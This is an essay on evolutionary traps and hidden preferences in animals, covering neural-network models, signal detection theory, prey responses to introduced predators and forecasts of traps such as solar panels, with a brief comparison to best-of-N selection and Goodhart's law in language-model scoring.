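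Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed evidence from insects, fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, including humans. They found the same two shapes of curve in all these groups, for both learned and inherited responses, and no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal stimulation. This regularity could help predict traps, but it applies to stimuli that vary along an already identified dimension. A beer bottle differs from a female beetle in many ways at once, so the curve for brownness alone would not have predicted how male beetles would respond to the bottle.

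### Many mechanisms, one record

In 1993, the biologists Arak and Enquist made a more general argument. Many different mechanisms can recognize the right mate, flower or egg equally well among the things an animal normally meets, yet respond differently to other things. Every recognition system will therefore have some hidden preferences, and a male, flower or chick that happens to match one will benefit. On this view, a peacock's tail may just be something females were already disposed to favour, rather than a sign that he is healthy.

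To support this, Enquist and Arak trained artificial neural networks, simple mathematical models of connected nerve cells. Each had a "retina" of 6 by 6 cells, a middle layer of ten cells and one output cell, which accepted or rejected the pattern on the retina. The networks learned to accept a crude picture of a long-tailed bird and to reject both random patterns and the same bird with a shorter tail. After training, they responded even more strongly to birds with tails longer than any in the training pictures.

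Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, describes trying to reproduce the result with Kubo and Iwasa. They used the same layout and birds, with a two-square tail for the right species and a one-square tail for the wrong one. They tested 20 networks per generation on 150 pictures each, adding a point when a network accepted the right bird and subtracting one when it accepted anything else. They then copied the ten best networks twice each, with small random changes, and repeated the process for 10,000 generations.

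The final networks accepted the right bird 98.1% of the time and the wrong one 2.6% of the time. They also accepted a bird with a three-square tail, which they had never seen before, quite often but significantly less often than the right bird. They showed no supernormal response. Kamo called Enquist and Arak's result "completely wrong". He suspects that they stopped training too early or selected networks less efficiently, but their paper gave too little detail to settle it.

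That is a strong objection to the claim that exaggerated preferences arise inevitably, but a weaker one to the idea of hidden preferences. The networks did respond definitely to the three-square tail, and their response to unfamiliar patterns depended on incidental details of the training. When Kamo's team left out the random patterns, the networks became much readier to accept unfamiliar ones. When the random patterns all had just two filled squares, the networks accepted a bird with overlong wings nearly as often as the right bird. An acceptance rate of 98.1% also leaves almost no room for any pattern to be accepted more often.

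Another of Kamo's findings seems harder to reconcile with Arak and Enquist's account. Repeated runs produced networks with completely different internal connections that still behaved very similarly, even on the test pictures. So mechanisms that do equally well on past options can differ greatly inside and still respond similarly to new options, at least when those are close to the old ones.

Kamo later worked with Enquist, so the disagreement looks narrower than the thesis suggests. In *The evolution of signal form*, Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) simulated senders and receivers that evolved together and concluded that receivers' biases can promote costly, exaggerated signals.

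A second dispute was about symmetry. Enquist and Arak reported in 1994 that networks came to favour symmetrical patterns as a by-product of having to recognize a signal from any angle. Bullock and Cliff, in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*, repeated the simulation and also got symmetrical patterns, but noticed that it had presented each pattern only at rotations of multiples of 90 degrees. When they used 16 orientations instead of four, the patterns evolved towards a single solid colour, which is symmetrical only because it is uniform, and patterns that started out symmetrical lost their structure.

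Enquist and Arak thus mistook an effect of how they had presented the patterns for a general preference. But Bullock and Cliff's own results leave room for arbitrary preferences. Their networks favoured bold colours, and which colour won depended on each network's initial random connections. Some runs that began with a solid green signal ended with a solid blue one.

Other biologists doubted that we could learn much about animals from such models. Kamo mentions Dawkins and Guilford, who criticized them in 1995 as too simple. A few dozen artificial cells that take a grid of squares as input have little in common with a bird's visual system, so a quirk of the network may have no counterpart in the bird. This criticism doesn't affect the logical point that a finite set of past options cannot determine the response to every possible new one, because that point doesn't depend on networks. But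 the models can't establish the size or direction of real animals' hidden preferences.

Evidence from animals is more direct. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* (Welsh, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) cites two species of cricket whose females prefer long trills that no cricket has yet evolved to sing. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly finds male Pacific field crickets by their song, and males have recently evolved quieter purring and rattling songs that help hide them from it. Welsh and colleagues played these new songs to female Pacific field crickets from Hawaii, and to others from Australia and French Polynesia, where neither the fly nor the new songs occur.

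In the field, the Australian and French Polynesian females discriminated strongly against most of the songs. Their descendants, reared in silence in the laboratory, approached both the rattling song and the ordinary song much more readily. Hawaiian females responded strongly to both songs in either setting. An animal's response to a new option can therefore depend on its own upbringing as well as its species' past. An experimenter who tested only laboratory crickets would have misjudged how wild ones respond.

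Hidden preferences might also carry over from another part of an animal's life, such as feeding. Nautilus discusses guppies whose taste for orange food could make females favour orange males. If the two preferences can't be separated, females might keep the preference for orange males even if it does them some harm, because the benefit of the food preference outweighs it. Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, tested this kind of link in neural networks. Selection on foraging preferences did affect mating preferences, but the effects were small and inconsistent, and the two could still evolve in different directions.

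### Why more options make it worse

So far the animal has faced one new option at a time. When it chooses among many, it has another problem, because the option that looks best may be good or the animal may have overestimated it.

Suppose that an option's apparent value M is its true value V plus an error X, where V and X are independent and have the same normal distribution with a mean of zero. An animal picks an option that looks 4 points better than average. Because V and X have the same distribution, each accounts on average for half of that apparent value, or 2 points.

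*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general rule for normal distributions, which is that the expected true excess equals h² times the apparent excess. Here h² is the share of the variation in apparent value that comes from true differences, so it is one half when true differences and error have equal variances. The rule has the same form as the breeder's equation, which predicts how much the next generation will improve when a farmer breeds only from the best animals.

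The next table shows this for an animal that picks whichever of several options looks best, assuming true value and error each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of options | Apparent excess of the best-looking | True excess, on average | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

In this case, more options still help the animal. It gets more from the option it picks, even though that option falls further short of what it expected. Discounting every option by half wouldn't improve its choice, because the options would stay in the same order.

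Picking the option that appears best goes wrong when an animal's errors in judging value are larger for some options than for others, as they probably are for new ones. Suppose there are equal numbers of familiar options, all worth 1, and new options, all worth 0. The animal's errors have a standard deviation of 1 for familiar options, because selection has had time to reduce them, and 2 for new ones. Among options that appear to be worth at least 1, the familiar ones outnumber the new by about 1.6 to 1. Among those that appear to be worth at least 5, the new ones outnumber the familiar by almost 200 to 1. With enough options to choose from, the animal will nearly always pick a new one, even though the new ones are worse.

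The same thing can happen in AI. In a common method called best-of-N sampling, a language model produces N answers, and a second model scores them and picks the highest-scoring one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows that a larger N can make the chosen answer worse, even when scores are normally distributed, if the scores of incorrect answers vary enough.

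Rare but huge errors have a similar effect. Suppose one option in 1,000 is a decoy that looks 20 points better than it is, and the animal judges all the others perfectly. True values still have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With 100 options, there is usually no decoy, and the animal's choice is worth 2.3 on average. With 1,000 options, there is a 63% chance of at least one decoy, and the average falls to 1.4.

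The decoys' errors are all the same size, so an animal that met enough decoys would at least choose the best one. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution, there may always be a larger error to find. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a result for errors that are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail. As the chooser demands a higher and higher apparent value, the average true value of the options that qualify falls back to that of an option picked at random, because a very high score almost always results from a very large error. If the errors have light enough tails and there is no limit to how good an option can be, the average true value instead grows without bound.

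*Whether or Where?* (2026) reports simulations with up to 512 options in which the change happens well before that limit. With normal errors, the true value of the chosen option kept improving as options were added. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levelled off. In the clearly heavy-tailed cases it rose and then fell, and in the worst of them the best-looking option was worse than a random pick.

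These effects are forms of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four versions: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The halving in the first example is regressional Goodhart, which arises whenever a measure tracks the goal imperfectly. Extremal Goodhart occurs when hard selection leads to options so unusual that the old link between measure and goal no longer holds, as with a surface that polarizes 99% of the light it reflects. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls the law "strong" when the measure's errors have such heavy tails that, among the top-scoring options, a higher score goes with a lower true value.

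How far the worst results apply to real choosers depends on the choosers' errors, which are hard to measure. Kwa and colleagues examined two models that developers use to score language models' answers and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Their more reassuring theorems require the errors to be independent of true value, but they warn that this is probably not the case. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption and found that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error have light tails. For animals, nobody seems to know how the errors are distributed, though the error is presumably large when a mayfly lays its eggs on a road, where they all die.

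A good record on past options doesn't give much protection either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model for choosing treatments that can be as accurate as one likes, on average, across past treatments assigned at random. Yet the treatment it rates highest achieves nothing, even with unlimited data. The model's errors are confined to a small part of the range, so they hardly affect its average accuracy, but a search for the highest predicted value selects a treatment from that part.

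A chooser that knew what its errors were like could correct for them. *Embedded Agency* describes a measure that is always off by exactly 10 points, up or down with equal odds, when true values are rarely more than 2 or 3 points from zero. Anyone who knows this can read a score of 11 as a true value of about 1, which removes almost all of the error. An insect with a similar rule would reject a surface with 99% polarization as probably not water and look for a less polarized one. The biting midges and long-legged flies in the row at 10 metres behaved a little like that, but such a rule could only have evolved if their ancestors had met artificial surfaces often enough for the mistake to reduce their survival or reproduction.

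## When does a new option become a trap?

A hidden preference can harm an animal only when the animal meets something that triggers it, and that thing may turn out to be harmless or useful. *Freeing Animals From Our Evolutionary Traps* (Zimmer, 2013) describes a Cuban tree frog in Florida that swallowed a Christmas light. For thousands of years, anything that glowed on a tree had been an insect, so the frog's ancestors benefited from attacking it. This frog survived and eventually spat out the bulb.

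*Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* sorts such encounters by what the animal does and what the option is worth to it.

| Response | Good option | Neutral option | Bad option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Correct | Wasted time and energy | Harm |
| Ignore | Missed benefit | Correct | Harm |
| Avoid | Missed benefit | Wasted time and energy | Correct |

The term "evolutionary trap" usually refers to an error in the top row. The beer bottle belongs in the neutral column because the glass doesn't hurt a male beetle, although he loses time and energy he could have spent on females. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* also counts errors in the other rows as traps if animals keep making them.

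Avoiding something neutral can harm an animal. Ellenberg and colleagues found in 2007 that yellow-eyed penguins exposed to unregulated tourism had a stronger hormonal stress response and produced fewer young.

In 2007, Gilroy and Sutherland drew attention to good options that animals neglect, which they called undervalued resources. In 2010, Patten and Kelly proposed the name "perceptual trap" for cases where the neglected option is a habitat. One of their examples was the lesser prairie-chicken, a North American grouse. People spray its oak grassland with herbicide so that more grass grows for cattle. Hens avoided the sprayed land, which had fewer shrubs, but those that nested there laid about as many eggs and nested successfully about as often as hens elsewhere. The thicker grass may have hidden their nests. The hens seem to have misjudged the sprayed land, but a hen that avoids land of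 equal quality loses little as long as there is room elsewhere.

### Weighing one error against the other

An animal can't see what an option is worth, so any rule it follows will sometimes be wrong. Signal detection theory works out which rule does best on average when a chooser has to act on an uncertain cue. Let p be the chance that an option with a given cue is good, b the benefit of approaching a good one and c the cost of approaching a bad one. If staying away earns nothing, approaching pays when

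p × b > (1 − p) × c

Suppose 90 of every 100 berries with a certain smell are edible. An edible berry is worth 1 and a poisonous one −5, so an animal that eats them all gains 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 per berry on average. Then people introduce a plant whose poisonous berries smell the same, and the animal meets 80 of them for every 100 of the old ones. Now only 90 of every 180 berries with that smell, or half, are edible. An animal that still eats them all loses 2 per berry on average (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2) and would do better to eat none.

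The outcome depends on how common the new berries are. With these gains and losses, eating benefits the animal on average as long as more than five in six berries (83%) are edible. If the animal met only five new berries for every 100 old ones, 86% would be edible, so the old rule would still benefit it on average, even though each new berry it ate would harm it.

Trying a new option is worthwhile when the chance that it is good exceeds c / (b + c), where b is the benefit of a good option and c is the harm from a bad one. Suppose an edible berry has a benefit of 1. If a poisonous berry does only 0.2 units of harm, a new berry is worth eating whenever the chance that it is edible exceeds 17%. If the harm is 50, the chance has to exceed 98%. Animals whose ancestors suffered little from mistakes will therefore try many new things, including harmful ones. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary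 Traps* predicts that animals that evolved among poisonous prey should be unlikely to try a new prey species even if it is perfectly edible. Similarly, bold individuals are more likely to approach a new danger, while cautious ones are more likely to miss a new benefit.

The same reasoning applies to running away. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, describe an animal that perceives a cue of varying strength, such as the loudness of a sound, and flees if the cue exceeds a threshold. The best threshold is the strength x at which

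P(x | predator) / P(x | no predator) = [(1 − d) / d] × [F / M]

Here d is the chance that a predator is present, F is the loss from fleeing for no reason, and M is the loss from failing to flee from a predator.

The next table applies this to three invented animals. Predators are present 10% of the time. Cue strength follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 for familiar harmless animals and 2 for familiar predators, and a standard deviation of 1. For the first animal, the baseline case, M is nine times F, so the right-hand side is 9 × 1/9 = 1 and the best threshold is 1, where the two curves cross. The second animal's past predators were so deadly that M was 90 times F, which lowers the best threshold to −0.15. The third animal has sharper senses, so its cues vary half as much, but its threshold is the same as the baseline. All three then meet a new predator that looks fairly harmless,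 with an average cue of 0.5, and a new harmless animal that looks fairly dangerous, with an average cue of 1.5.

| How often the animal flees from | Familiar harmless animal | Familiar predator | New predator | New harmless animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16% | 84% | 31% | 69% |
| Deadlier past predators | 56% | 98% | 74% | 95% |
| Sharper senses | 2% | 98% | 16% | 84% |

A history of deadly predators protects the animal against the new predator but also makes it flee from almost everything else. The animal with sharper senses does best in the old environment but worse than the baseline animal with either newcomer. It rarely faced doubtful cases, so it confidently treats the new predator as harmless and the new harmless animal as a predator. Trimmer and colleagues found that prey that used to tell safety from danger easily can do especially badly when harmless newcomers appear.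 Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019) found in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators* that such prey can also be more susceptible to new predators.

Trimmer and colleagues also modelled how needless fear affects an animal over its lifetime. In each period, the animal either forages, which adds one unit to its energy reserves, or hides, which uses one unit. It breeds when its reserves are high enough. They then added harmless newcomers, such as ecotourists, that the animal couldn't tell from predators. The animal died sooner, even though the newcomers never killed it and it never starved, because it always foraged when its reserves ran very low. Hiding from the newcomers left it hungry more often, so it more often had to forage when a real predator might be near.

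In one version, tourists were present 22.5% of the time, and the animal's expected number of young fell by about 75%. Even after its thresholds and timing of breeding had evolved to suit the new conditions, the number was still more than 60% below the original. A better threshold didn't help much because the animal still couldn't tell tourists from predators. Similarly, an animal that learns to refuse the berries stops losing 2 per berry but doesn't get back the 0.4 it used to gain.

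Considering an animal's whole lifetime can reverse the simple equation's standard prediction that prey should flee more readily where predators are more common. In *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues show that in many biological scenarios prey should respond less to an ambiguous cue when there are more predators. Where predators are common, an animal that hid at every hint of danger would have little time left to eat.

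### What raises the risk

In *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps*, Robertson, Rehage and Sih (2013) tried to predict which new options will trap animals. According to Zimmer, they predict a trap is more likely to work if it resembles a cue that animals used in the past, especially if that cue was reliable or if rejecting it would have been disastrous. They also surveyed 445 studies of traps and found that 86% of severe traps combined danger with heightened attraction. That figure covers only known traps, so it leaves out attractive new options that turned out to be safe.

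The table combines their predictions with those in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* and what follows from the signal detection model.

| Factor | Animals are more likely to accept a harmful option if | Animals are more likely to reject a good option if |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | It looks, smells or sounds like something good | It looks, smells or sounds like something dangerous |
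| Number of cues | They rely on one cue, and the option has it | They rely on one cue, and the option lacks it |
| Past costs | Missing a good option cost more than accepting a bad one | Accepting a bad option cost more than missing a good one |
| Speed of past change | Conditions were so stable that a fixed response worked | Conditions changed too slowly or too fast for trying things out to pay |
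| Variety of past experience | They met few kinds of danger | They met few kinds of good option |

Salmon show the risk of relying on one cue. Young salmon learn the smell of their home stream during a short period early in life and later use it to find their way back to breed. The smell was reliable as long as nothing interfered with it, but depending on it makes salmon particularly vulnerable to chemical pollution.

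How readily an animal should try an unfamiliar food depends on how fast the food's value changes. Suppose that a familiar food is always worth 5 per meal, while an unfamiliar one is worth 12 in good times, which occur a third of the time, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4. If the unfamiliar food's value changes at random from meal to meal, the animal should stick to the familiar food. Now suppose that good and bad times each last ten meals. An animal that tries the unfamiliar food at the first meal of each period, and keeps eating it only if it is good, gets 120 in a good period and 45 in a bad one. It averages 70 per period, compared with 50 for an animal that never tries the food. If each period lasted for thousands of meals, trying the food would still be worthwhile, but only very occasionally. Animals that evolved under moderately fast change should therefore be the most willing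 to try something new, provided that doing so used to involve little loss.

Varied experience can make an animal more or less wary of new things, depending on what it encountered. In a 2007 experiment by Marples and colleagues, chicks that had eaten many palatable new foods became less wary of the next one. This helps the chicks if the next food is nutritious but harms them if it is toxic. Encounters with many different predators should make an animal warier.

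### Do animals recognise new predators that resemble old ones?

Most tests of these ideas have studied how prey respond to predators. These tests provide only indirect evidence about traps, because an animal that fails to flee from a new predator has usually overlooked the danger rather than preferred it.

In *Naiveté is not forever*, Carthey and Banks (2015) exposed foraging bush rats, a native Australian rodent, to the body odour of different predators. They filmed the rats and measured how much food the animals left, because frightened animals stop foraging sooner. Dogs, foxes and cats have hunted native mammals in Australia for only about 150 years, but another dog, the dingo, has been there for about 4,000. The rats left more food and were more watchful when they smelled dog, but their responses to fox and cat odour were mixed.

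*Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* found the same pattern in bandicoots, which are small marsupials. Mainland bandicoots, which had lived with dingoes, avoided dogs, but bandicoots on an island did not. The paper also cites Pacific island skinks that respond to the smell of Pacific rats, which have lived there for thousands of years, but not to the smell of ship rats.

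These results fit the cue similarity hypothesis, which holds that prey respond better to a new predator if it resembles a familiar one. But a domestic dog is about as similar to a dingo as a new predator could be, so the results don't show how close the resemblance has to be. Another possible explanation is that dogs are more dangerous to these animals than cats are. Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022), in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, raise this possibility about an earlier study in which bandicoots foraged less in gardens with dogs than in gardens with cats.

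Wallach and colleagues pooled 134 experiments from 26 studies of how 36 species of small mammal respond to predators' scent. The scents of introduced and native predators raised the animals' wariness by about the same amount, 0.6 standard deviations. Wariness of an introduced predator did not detectably depend on how similar or closely related it was to a native one. Larger prey were warier, perhaps because predators of the size studied hunt them more. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* also found that small mammals in the deserts of Australia, North America and Israel became similarly vigilant when they smelled foxes, although foxes reached Australia only in the 19th century.

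This counts against the idea that prey need thousands of years to recognise a predator. It is weaker evidence about first encounters, because Wallach and colleagues included only prey that already lived alongside the predator. This left out any population that a new predator had wiped out, and the survivors had had time to learn or adapt. The estimates for similarity were also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

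A broader analysis by Anton and colleagues (2020), which included inexperienced prey, did find that resemblance mattered. Prey were least wary of introduced predators that had no native relative in the same genus. On average, prey were naive in the sea and in fresh water, but not on land.

### Does a varied past help?

In 2006 the biologist Daniel Blumstein proposed the multiple-predator hypothesis, which predicts that prey that lose one predator will keep their defences against it as long as they still face others. An animal that can escape from one predator but not from another still gets eaten, so selection should favour genes that keep the defences together. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* extends the idea to entirely new predators, which prey should handle better if they evolved among many kinds of predator.

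The best-known evidence comes from tammar wallabies. Carthey and Blumstein (2018), in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, report that wallabies on islands without predatory mammals could still recognise such mammals if the island had other predators, but rapidly lost the ability if it had no predators at all. *What Need for Speed?* found a similar pattern in island lizards, which sprinted fastest where there were predatory mammals, slower where there were only other predators, and slowest where there were none. This is evidence that a past with varied predators preserves lizards' ability to escape, but not that it helps them recognise predators.

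Prey that have never met a whole class of predators can fare very badly. The kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, nests on the ground and makes easily located mating calls. These traits didn't matter much before people brought in predatory mammals. Carthey and Blumstein give the kakapo's population as 126.

Isolation doesn't always have this effect. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* cites California ground squirrels that still recognise rattlesnakes more than 70,000 years after their populations were separated from the snakes. Living with a predator doesn't guarantee that an animal will recognise it, either. *From tameness to wariness* tested how two lizard species introduced to Menorca respond to the scent of snakes that live there. One moved in slow motion and waved its tail at the scent of a snake that may hunt it. The other showed no reaction, although it shares its whole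 range on the island with the snakes.

Even animals with similarly varied pasts can respond differently to the same predator. *Responses to terrestrial nest predators by endemic and introduced Hawaiian birds* reports how two introduced species reacted to a model snake. The red-billed leiothrix, which had snakes among its past predators, reacted strongly, as the multiple-predator hypothesis predicts. The other species responded very differently. Ehlman and colleagues concluded from their model that a history of abundant or diverse predators can reduce the harm done by some new predators but increases it under some conditions.

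A prediction based on the harm done by past errors has also failed in wood frogs. If errors about predators do more harm than errors about harmless things, animals should generalise more broadly about one than the other. But Ferrari and Chivers reported in 2011 that wood frogs generalise about both to a similar extent.

### Right for the wrong reason

Prey can recognise a predator and still not survive it. Carthey and Blumstein describe prey that respond in the wrong way, for example by freezing when the predator hunts by scent. Other prey respond in the right way but too slowly, or hide for so long that they lose time for feeding. All of these would count as successes in an experiment that measures only whether prey notice a scent.

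The reason prey recognise a new predator also matters. Carthey and Blumstein list eight hypotheses about how prey respond to predators and warn that researchers are tempted to pick one after seeing the result. For example, *Native reptiles alter their foraging in the presence of the olfactory cues* tested two Australian reptiles with the scent of cats and foxes. The researchers expected the reptiles to be naive because they had lived with these predators for only about 150 years. Both species responded to the scent in ways that probably reduce the risk. The researchers then suggested that a long history with quolls, which are native predatory marsupials, and dingoes had given the reptiles a general ability to recognise predators.

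That may be right, but the reptiles had the same history before the experiment, when the authors predicted the opposite. The reptiles might also have learned about cats and foxes, or adapted to them, within the 150 years. Or they might respond to sulphurous compounds that digested meat leaves in an animal's scent, which would mark almost any predator as dangerous. These explanations fit the experiment equally well but lead to different predictions about the next predator to arrive. If the reptiles recognise digested meat, they should be wary of the new predator from the first day, but they probably won't be if they had to learn about cats and foxes one at a time.

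## Were the traps predictable in advance?

Biologists explained most of the known traps only after discovering them. Gwynne and Rentz came across beetles on bottles by chance, and only then tested which bottles attracted them. Their explanation is convincing, but there is no record of anyone predicting that male jewel beetles would try to mate with beer bottles. Researchers can also adjust an explanation, unlike a forecast, to fit a result they have already seen, as they did when Australian reptiles unexpectedly recognised cats and foxes.

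A forecast about a new option can be right or wrong about four things:

- whether the option will be a trap
- the direction of the preference, such as whether animals will like more or less of a cue than they are used to
- the strength of the preference
- which species will fall into the trap

The trays of oil beside the Hudson's tributaries show why it helps to predict the direction of a response, its exact shape and its harm separately. Anyone who knew that aquatic flies find water by polarized light could have guessed the general direction of their response, but not the dip in two families' catches or how steeply each family's numbers would rise. The trays measured only attraction, so they could not show whether a road or a car with the same polarization would harm the flies.

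A good forecast also has to beat an easy guess. If eight out of ten species are attracted to some new surface, someone who predicts attraction in all ten will be right about eight without knowing how the species differ. Someone who predicted a trap in each of the 13 marine studies with a clear difference in fitness would have been right six times.

### The next shiny surface

The clearest successful predictions come from research on polarized light. The 1998 studies of asphalt and crude oil explained traps that already existed, but they also identified a cue that researchers can measure on any surface. Before a new material had killed any mayflies, researchers could now measure how strongly it polarizes light, predict that water-seeking insects would approach it, and test the prediction by placing some of the material in a field.

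Solar panels were an obvious candidate for a trap because they are dark and smooth. In 2010, Horváth and colleagues reported field experiments in which mayflies, horseflies and other insects showed egg-laying behaviour over the panels more often than over surfaces that polarized light less strongly, including water.

If polarization attracted the insects, breaking up the polarizing surface should make it less attractive. The team tested panels divided by white lines, which don't polarize light, and found them 10 to 26 times less attractive than the same panels without the lines. Robertson and Blumstein list the white grid among their remedies for traps and write that it eliminates the attraction, but this slightly overstates the result. The grid leaves most of the panel as dark and warm as before, so the experiment is also good evidence that the insects were responding to polarization.

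This forecast was right about the direction of the preference and about the danger, since eggs laid on a panel die. It was less informative about the strength of the preference. White lines cover only a small part of a panel, but they reduce its attraction by far more than the proportion of the area they cover.

Predicting which species will respond has been harder. Anti-reflective coatings also make panels polarize light less, so they should work much as the grid does, but Száz and colleagues found in 2016 that they helped only some aquatic insects. Robertson and Blumstein cite an estimate that large solar installations kill 140,000 birds a year in the United States, but we can't infer from the insect experiments how many of those birds, if any, mistook the panels for water.

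Knowing the cues also helped with a more complicated trap that involves two of them. Street lamps on a bridge draw insects up from the river, and the asphalt then polarizes the lamplight, which makes the insects lay their eggs on the road. Egri and colleagues (2017) left the road as it was but put lamps at the base of a bridge, giving the insects a brighter light to approach near the water. According to Robertson and Blumstein, the insects stayed there and laid their eggs successfully.

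### Lures as forecasts

Robertson, Ostfeld and Keesing (2017), in *Trojan Females and Judas Goats*, argue that wildlife managers can control pests by building evolutionary traps for them. Whoever builds a lure expects a particular species to approach it, so a lure that works confirms a prediction made in advance.

Their most dramatic case is the removal of all the feral goats, more than 230,000 of them, from three of the Galápagos Islands. Hunters on the ground killed or captured 84% of the goats, and hunters in aircraft removed another 15%. Earlier campaigns had failed to remove the last few goats, which are the hardest to find and will rebuild the population if left alive. The managers therefore released captured females with radio collars, known as Judas goats, which sought out other goats. Hunters followed the signal and shot the goats they had joined. In the last phase, the managers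 sterilised the females and gave them hormones that kept them in heat, so that even wary males came to them.

This was a fairly safe prediction. A Judas goat is a real goat, so the managers only had to assume that other goats would go on behaving as they always had. The difference was that joining this goat was now dangerous. Other methods of control work in the same way, such as releasing sterile males that females can't tell from fertile ones, or treating livestock with a pesticide that kills ticks without repelling them. In the terms used for habitats, these are equal-preference traps. Designing them doesn't require knowing how a preference extends to unfamiliar things.

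Trap crops are a better test. The larvae of some African moths bore into maize stems, and the adult females choose where to lay their eggs by smell. Khan and colleagues (2008) identified plants that give off a rich mixture of the chemicals that attract these moths. When farmers grow these plants around their maize, the moths prefer to lay on them, but the larvae can't develop properly there. Predicting this severe trap meant being right both that the moths would prefer the new plants to maize and that their larvae would do worse on them.

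Robertson and colleagues also stress how precisely a deliberate trap can target one species, though this depends on the cue. The scent of a female in heat attracts males of her own species, while a sheet of black plastic attracts almost any insect looking for water.

Successful lures are still weaker evidence of foresight than they seem, because people can keep trying lures until one works. Suppose a pest controller has 20 candidate lures, each with an independent 10% chance of attracting the pest. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, even though a prediction that any particular lure would work would be wrong nine times out of ten. It is easier to find something an animal will like than to predict whether it will like a given object. For roads and beer bottles, we need the second kind of prediction, since nobody chose those objects for their effect on insects.

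### Networks with the history of a frog

For solar panels and trap crops, biologists already knew which cue the animals responded to. Researchers studying the túngara frog, a small frog from Central America, asked whether a model could predict preferences when nobody had specified which features of a signal matter.

A male túngara frog calls with a whine and can add one or more short "chucks". Females choose the call with chucks about 84% of the time. Biologists measure this preference by playing calls through loudspeakers and watching which loudspeaker a female approaches. The same method lets them test her on calls from other species or calls that no frog has made.

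In 1998 the biologists Steven Phelps and Michael Ryan used simulated selection to produce artificial neural networks, selecting only for recognition of the túngara frog's call. They then gave the networks many calls that had played no part in the selection, and the networks' responses predicted those of real females. Like Enquist and Arak's networks, which had learned to recognise an imaginary bird, these were simple, but Phelps and Ryan could check them against a living species.

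Phelps and Ryan (2000), in *History influences signal recognition*, also asked what else shapes the response to a new call. Animals often attend to only a few features of a complicated signal. Phelps and Ryan suspected that the choice of features depends partly on recognition mechanisms inherited from earlier species, which had different calls to recognise. To test this, they gave networks different evolutionary histories before selecting them all to recognise the túngara call.

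The networks became equally good at recognising the frog's call, but they responded differently to new calls. The networks whose history most resembled the one biologists had inferred for the frog responded most like real females.

In a hypothetical example, female frogs must tell a short call that falls in pitch from long, steady background noise. The ancestors of one lineage had to tell calls apart by pitch, and those of another by length. Each lineage still uses its ancestors' rule.

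| Sound | Rule A: accept if the pitch falls | Rule B: accept if it is short |
|---|---|---|
| Own call: short, falling | Accept | Accept |
| Background noise: long, steady | Reject | Reject |
| New call: long, falling | Accept | Reject |
| New call: short, steady | Reject | Accept |

Both rules work perfectly for the present task, so selection for that task can't favor one over the other. The difference between them is a hidden preference, and someone who knew the two lines' histories could have predicted which new call each line would accept.

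This also helps explain why Kamo's networks responded alike to test pictures despite ending up with very different internal connections. All his runs had faced the same selection throughout, while the túngara networks had faced different selection earlier on. The two results fit together if chance differences in wiring matter less than differences in what a network, or its ancestors, once had to distinguish. This is only a plausible reading, because the two groups used different kinds of network and different tasks.

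Phelps and Ryan compared their networks with "known responses" of females, which predated the model. They selected the networks to recognise the call and did not fit them to those responses, which makes the match impressive. Still, a researcher who already knows the responses may unintentionally choose a design that reproduces them.

In a third study, the prediction came before the test on animals. Phelps, Ryan and Rand (2001) found that networks with a simulated history developed a bias towards calls that resembled ancestral ones, although nobody had selected for this bias at the end. They then tested female frogs for the same bias and found a strong one towards calls resembling the call that biologists had inferred for a recent ancestor. This preference would be hard to guess from the frog's present needs, since a female gains nothing today by approaching the call of an extinct species.

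Similarity to the familiar call would have been a less reliable guide. In another experiment, females heard series of calls that changed step by step from their own species' call towards the calls of five foreign species. Within each series, females responded steadily less as the calls became less like the túngara call. But a foreign call's overall similarity to the túngara call did not predict which series would get stronger responses.

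### Where the frog forecasts fall short

Forecasts about one frog species don't carry over easily to its relatives. Tarano and Ryan (2002) tested *Physalaemus enesefae*, a relative of the túngara frog whose males give a plain call. To this call they added, in turn, a túngara chuck, a squawk from a second species, and a wavering opening from a third. They also played the call in pairs, as males of a fourth species do. Because túngara females strongly prefer calls with chucks, one might expect *P. enesefae* females to like at least some of these changes.

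The females preferred none of the altered calls. Individual females didn't choose consistently when they heard the same pair of calls again, so the lack of an average preference was not due to some females liking the additions and others disliking them. Males did not call back more vigorously to the altered calls either.

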